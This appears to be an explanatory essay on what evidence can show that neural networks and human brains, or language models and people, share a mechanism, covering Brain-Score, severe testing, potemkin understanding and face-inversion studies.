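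The network and the brain also have to be solving the same task. A classifier learns from still photographs to reproduce labels, some of which are wrong. Fel and colleagues think part of the recent progress could come from shortcuts specific to ImageNet, which would raise a network's score without making it better at seeing. Above human accuracy, a network can improve only by correctly labeling photographs that people get wrong, so we have less reason to expect further progress to make it more humanlike. That cannot be the whole explanation, because networks' scores for predicting neurons on Brain-Score began to fall at about 70% accuracy, well below the human level.

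People use vision to move around, handle things and follow events, as well as to name objects. Brains also work with limited energy and slow signals. Cao and Yamins expect similar solutions only to the extent that the tasks and resources are similar, so differences between a brain and a large image classifier would not surprise them.

Linsley and colleagues propose training networks on experience closer to a developing animal's, such as moving through a simulated world and seeing objects from changing viewpoints. Smaller experiments of this kind have had mixed results. The researchers suspect that these experiments used too little training data, and that new methods of generating realistic scenes could now provide enough.

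## What evidence could show that two systems share a mechanism?

No single test can show that two systems share a mechanism, but some kinds of evidence rule out far more alternatives than others. Equal scores on a task rule out very little. Stronger evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, in the input or inside the systems, and checking whether both systems respond in the same way. The test must also suit both systems, because an unsuitable test can make similar systems look different.

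### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do when a task calls on that knowledge. English speakers get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to networks. A network can succeed without the ability the testers had in mind, like the one that told stars from moons by their position. It can also fail despite having the ability, because the test suits human eyes and hands.

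Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had this problem. Babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported things to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, which may be because they cannot control their hands well.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may not have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the human capacity for language.

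Researchers who compare people with networks rarely take such precautions, according to Firestone. A small child would almost certainly score low on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, despite having a human brain.

### Making the comparison fair

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and networks fairer: give the network human limits, give people the network's limits, or adapt the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues gave networks a human limit by adding a filter that imitates the eye, and changes to images that misled those networks then influenced people too. Zhou and Firestone gave people a network's limits by making them choose from its labels, although people agreed with the network less when Dujmović and colleagues offered more tempting alternative labels. Psychologists who compare animals with people routinely adapt the task, for example by rewarding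 rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate all three.

Ullman and colleagues showed people and CNNs smaller and smaller pieces of photographs. People could name an aeroplane from a patch that showed its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapsed when the patch shrank slightly further. The CNNs' accuracy declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people depend on distinct features, which they called atoms of recognition, and that CNNs do not. This apparent difference between people and CNNs disappeared when researchers later adapted the task.

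However, the patches came from experiments on people. Funke and colleagues repeated the test with patches chosen using a CNN's own responses, and the CNN's accuracy then dropped just as sharply. The two systems still needed different patches, so they relied on different features. Firestone considers this difference smaller than the original one, much as a child who prefers stickers to money may still learn from rewards the way an adult does.

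The method probably causes some of the sharp drop. A patch counts as the smallest recognisable one only if slightly smaller patches can't be recognised, so we would expect a drop for whichever system the researchers used to find the patches. The corrected experiment removes the evidence for a difference, but it is only weak evidence that people and CNNs recognise patches in the same way.

Another difference that remains is in judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. In 2018, a team led by Junkyung Kim trained nine CNNs on puzzles made of simple drawn shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging sameness. Firestone points out that giving the networks human limits would not remove this difference, since people did better, and that people and networks had the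 same two answers to choose from. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (a DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues say that networks have since had some success with the task, but only when the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

Adjustments of this kind need a limit, because enough of them might make almost any difference disappear. An adjustment is fair if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being studied. For example, blurring a network's pictures is fair when studying how the brain recognises objects after the eye has processed the image, but not when testing whether the network can detect as much detail as a person.

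### Can good predictions come from the wrong mechanism?

Even a fair test may not show whether two systems share a mechanism. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on how well networks predict human answers or brain activity. In such studies, the pictures differ in many ways at once and each network gets one score averaged over all of them, so a high score doesn't show which features of the pictures produced it. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one factor, such as texture, and compare the results with and without the change.

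Their simplest example is a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has no gears. They also describe an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues that used representational similarity analysis, a common measure. Researchers calculate how different the activity is for every pair of pictures, once in the brain and once in the network. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. A high score does not require any unit in the network to respond like any neuron.

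Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs with a small added patch of pixels whose position indicated the class. Suppose faces and animals produce similar activity in a monkey's brain, and cars produce very different activity. The researchers can then put the patches for faces and animals close together and the patch for cars far from both. A network that relies only on the patches will also treat faces and animals as similar and cars as different. With patches arranged on this principle, the network matched the activity of monkey IT neurons as closely as networks that had trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered photographs.

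The researchers needed the brain data to arrange the patches, so the experiment doesn't show that such a coincidence is common. But shape and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that responds to texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues also cite evidence that untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well.

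The scores can also be unstable. When Bowers and colleagues checked Brain-Score, it compared networks with IT using data from five studies of three monkeys in total, with two very similar sets of pictures. For V1, an earlier visual area, the benchmark used two datasets, and networks' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One version of MobileNet scored 0.783 on one dataset, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on the other, which put it outside the top 110.

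Bowers and colleagues want researchers to use what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A test is severe if a false claim would very probably fail it. *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, says that severe tests matter especially for models as opaque as neural networks. A 2026 post on the blog Error Statistics explains that, on this view, predicting better than a rival model does not meet even the weakest standard of evidence for a shared mechanism, because the comparison would not have exposed the claim if it were false.

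### The replies

Some of the researchers behind Brain-Score replied in *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023). They argue that a model of vision must accept any image as input, and that a model built for one illusion covers almost none of the images people can see. They doubt that a collection of such models would ever form a theory of vision. They also object that Bowers and colleagues name no better alternative to neural networks. They see no conflict between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because an experiment can become another benchmark. They had already added Baker and Elder's test with Frankenstein silhouettes to Brain-Score, and some networks came as close to the human results as the noise in those results allowed.

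In a reply printed with Bowers et al. (2023), Tal Golan and 14 colleagues compare neural networks to a language for stating hypotheses. They argue that one network's failure refutes one hypothesis, not the language. They cite texture bias as a failure that led researchers to train better networks. They also see no need to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments, since a good model should account for the results of both.

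Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that networks fail many psychological tests but expect the failures to be temporary. Some networks, for example, now have a shape bias similar to people's. Wichmann and colleagues want models to both predict and explain, because they would not trust an explanation that predicts nothing.

In their answer, Bowers and colleagues say they do not want to abandon neural networks, although many of the replies had assumed they did. Their article lists further work on such networks as one of several ways forward. They consider the ability to process photographs useful but not essential in a model. As an alternative they point to JIM, a 1992 model that recognises only simple line drawings but reproduces several findings about how people combine parts into objects. They also agree with turning controlled experiments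 into benchmarks, and are building their own set, MindSet. But they warn that a single average score would again hide how a network responds to each experimental change.

Bowers and colleagues complain that DiCarlo and colleagues never address their main objection, that a network may predict the data from the wrong features. Golan and colleagues partly concede this objection, writing that studies using many natural images risk inconclusive results. The replies therefore do little to weaken the original argument about whether good prediction shows a shared mechanism. They are stronger on the separate question of which models are the best available, because a model that cannot process a photograph makes no predictions about most of what people see.

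### Exams and potemkins

Exams raise the same problem for language models. Companies often report models' scores on tests written for people, such as school and medical exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why a few questions are enough to test a person, and whether the same reason applies to a model.

They answer that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of the usual five, seven and five, will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus in a predictable way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore catch every common misunderstanding.

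To make this precise, they take the set X of all texts that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of texts for which

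if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets the whole keystone right must therefore have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but its interpretation differs from f\*. Each text on which the two differ is called a potemkin, after the villages of fake house fronts that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

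A simplified example shows how the inference fails.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Definition | Judges a 5-7-5 poem | Judges a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Right | Right |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Model with potemkin understanding | Right | Right | Wrong |

Asking for a definition is useless as a test of understanding because the fourth row is possible. It would be enough if the first three rows were the only possibilities. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand in the same ways as people. The condition could be slightly weaker, since an exam would also work for a model with only some of the human misunderstandings. The unintended rules that o3 found for ConceptARC puzzles suggest that models also have misunderstandings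 that people don't.

### How common are potemkins?

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce their own examples, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly identified that its own line did not rhyme.

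They also tested whether each model's responses were consistent with one another. In one test, a model produced an example and then judged it in a new conversation. In another, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers.

For tasks with two possible answers, the researchers doubled the error rate in their published figures so that guessing would score 1. The last column gives the error rates without this doubling.

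| Test | Published rate | Actual share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples, after a correct definition | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples, after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples, after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Disagreeing with its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Disagreeing with its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

These rates are still high for concepts that the models could define. The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the formal argument does not depend on the rates.

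The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but they didn't give the tasks to a human comparison group. They report only that some of the models' failures are ones that a person who understood the concept would not make. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but still fail to spot it in a long Reddit post, the kind of text used in the psychology questions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias anthropofabulation, which means scoring other systems against an inflated idea of what people can do.

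Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as a definition. Passing it made a model only slightly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding test, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

The automatic test also ignores Firestone's distinction: it treats every disagreement as a misunderstanding, though a wrong answer could also come from a slip. The researchers describe its result as a lower bound because a model can fail to notice its own mistakes. But some of the errors it counts may be slips, so the result may not be a lower bound on misunderstandings. Repeating each question several times would help to separate misunderstandings from slips, since a real misunderstanding should produce the same mistake again.

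### Looking inside

With enough questions, an examiner could in principle find every potemkin. But even a complete record of a system's answers would not reveal its mechanism. For example, the two networks of Kumar and colleagues draw identical skulls by different mechanisms.

The internal differences are easy to see. These networks take only a position as input, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each unit's activity over the whole grid as a picture. In the bred network, separate units correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Many units in the conventionally trained network show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

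Changing one weight at a time confirmed the difference. One weight in the bred network opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, but no weight in the trained network has such an orderly effect. The researchers call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it stores the two halves of the face separately, and entangled, because a change to one part spoils others.

The trained network might still have tidy features that are each spread over many units, which would look untidy when the units are examined one at a time. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the activity along the directions in which it varied most, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results make hidden tidy features less likely, though there are many other ways to combine units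 that they did not try.

They suspect that large language models are also fractured. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time instead of 9. They conclude that it used different methods for objects and animals. That is possible, but a single method could also fail if the word "geese" interfered with reading the number. Later models rarely make such mistakes, and we cannot tell from their answers alone whether they have one method of adding or several.

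Nobody can vary the connections in a person's brain one by one, but Sexton and Love (2022) used brain data to intervene on a network. They converted the brain's response to a picture with a linear formula and substituted the result for the activity that the same picture produced in one layer of the network. The network could still name objects better than chance, which Sexton and Love took as evidence that brain and network represent objects similarly. But the substitution reduced its accuracy from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. In their answer, Bowers and colleagues add that the formula might have turned the brain's information about shape into the texture information that the network uses. So even an intervention can mislead if it depends on a flexible translation between the two systems.

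### Fine and coarse tasks

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved a result about how far similarity on one task extends to another. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the internal activity of two networks and Y the correct answer to a task. They call the networks functionally similar on that task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Two networks are similar on a task if anyone who knows the activity of either one learns nothing more about the answer from the activity of the other. Networks that are similar on one task are also similar on any coarser task whose answer depends only on the answer to the first. For example, two networks that contain the same information about whether a picture shows a maple, an oak or a trout also contain the same information about whether it shows a tree or a fish. The reverse does not hold, because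 two networks can both separate trees from fish when only one of them can tell a maple from an oak.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. They used a method called stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection. They measured similarity as the combined network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the late layers, so scores of 63% and 70% give a similarity of 0.9. For nearly every pair of networks, similarity was at least as high with 20 groups as with 100 classes. They attribute the rare exceptions to noise in training the connection.

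The hardest task in this scheme is reconstructing the whole input. Networks that contain the same information about the input are similar on every task that depends only on the input. In the experiments, however, two networks often did equally well on a task even when one network's activity was hard to reconstruct from the other's. The experiments compared only image networks with the same general architecture.

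This is a reason to test fine distinctions when comparing networks with people. Agreement on a dog's breed is better evidence than agreement that it is an animal. The result fits the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But the result concerns what information a system contains, not how the system arrived at it. Quicksort and Mergesort would pass this test on both input and output, because they start with the same list and produce the same sorted list, though they sort it by different steps.

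### What each kind of evidence rules out

The table puts the main kinds of evidence in rough order, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same average score | Systems that cannot do the task | Any shortcut that works on the test |
| Same errors, or good prediction of brain activity | Rules that fail on clearly different items | Different cues that go together in the test |
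| Same response when one factor changes | Reliance on a different cue, among those tested | Cues that nobody varied |
| Correct predictions for many new changes | Models that fit only the results already known | Different procedures with the same decision rule |
| Same effect of matching changes inside both systems | Many procedures that differ inside | Parts that nobody changed |

Even a careful experiment in a lower row can provide weaker evidence than a good one in a higher row if the lower-row experiment uses few pictures or an unfair task. Controversial stimuli, on which two models disagree, can make any test of behaviour more efficient. Experiments in the last row usually can't be done on people, so most claims that people and networks share a mechanism depend on the two rows above it.

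### Upside-down faces

People recognise upside-down faces much less well than upright ones, and inversion harms their recognition of faces more than that of most other objects. If a network recognises upright faces as accurately as people do, that accuracy alone is no reason to expect the same effect, because the network could rely on features that look the same either way up.

Turning pictures upside down is a controlled experiment because it changes only their orientation. In a reply to Bowers and colleagues, Yovel and Abudarham report that networks, like people, have more trouble with upside-down faces than with upside-down objects. This rules out a method that ignores orientation, and the human finding seems to carry over to networks.

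But comparing faces with objects changes more than one factor, because a network may have had more practice telling individual faces apart. Researchers including Yovel trained networks with the same number of images per category, for example to identify individual human faces and individual birds of one species. Turning the pictures upside down impaired recognition about equally in both cases. The effect in networks therefore seems to come from practice with upright examples, not from anything special about faces.

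Most of the evidence so far suggests that practice does not explain why people show a larger effect for faces. According to Bowers and colleagues, most studies find this difference even among experts on another category, such as bird watchers. Yovel and colleagues suggest, however, that bird watchers still have more practice with faces than with birds. If they are right, practice could explain the effect in both people and networks, which Bowers and colleagues say would be a good example of a network explaining a psychological finding.

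A network trained on upright faces will probably do worse on upside-down ones, which is easy to check. That result would not show that the network has a special process for faces, even if people have one, because the network may just have had more practice with upright faces. Training a network equally on upright and upside-down faces would help distinguish these explanations, since most of the effect should disappear if practice is the cause.
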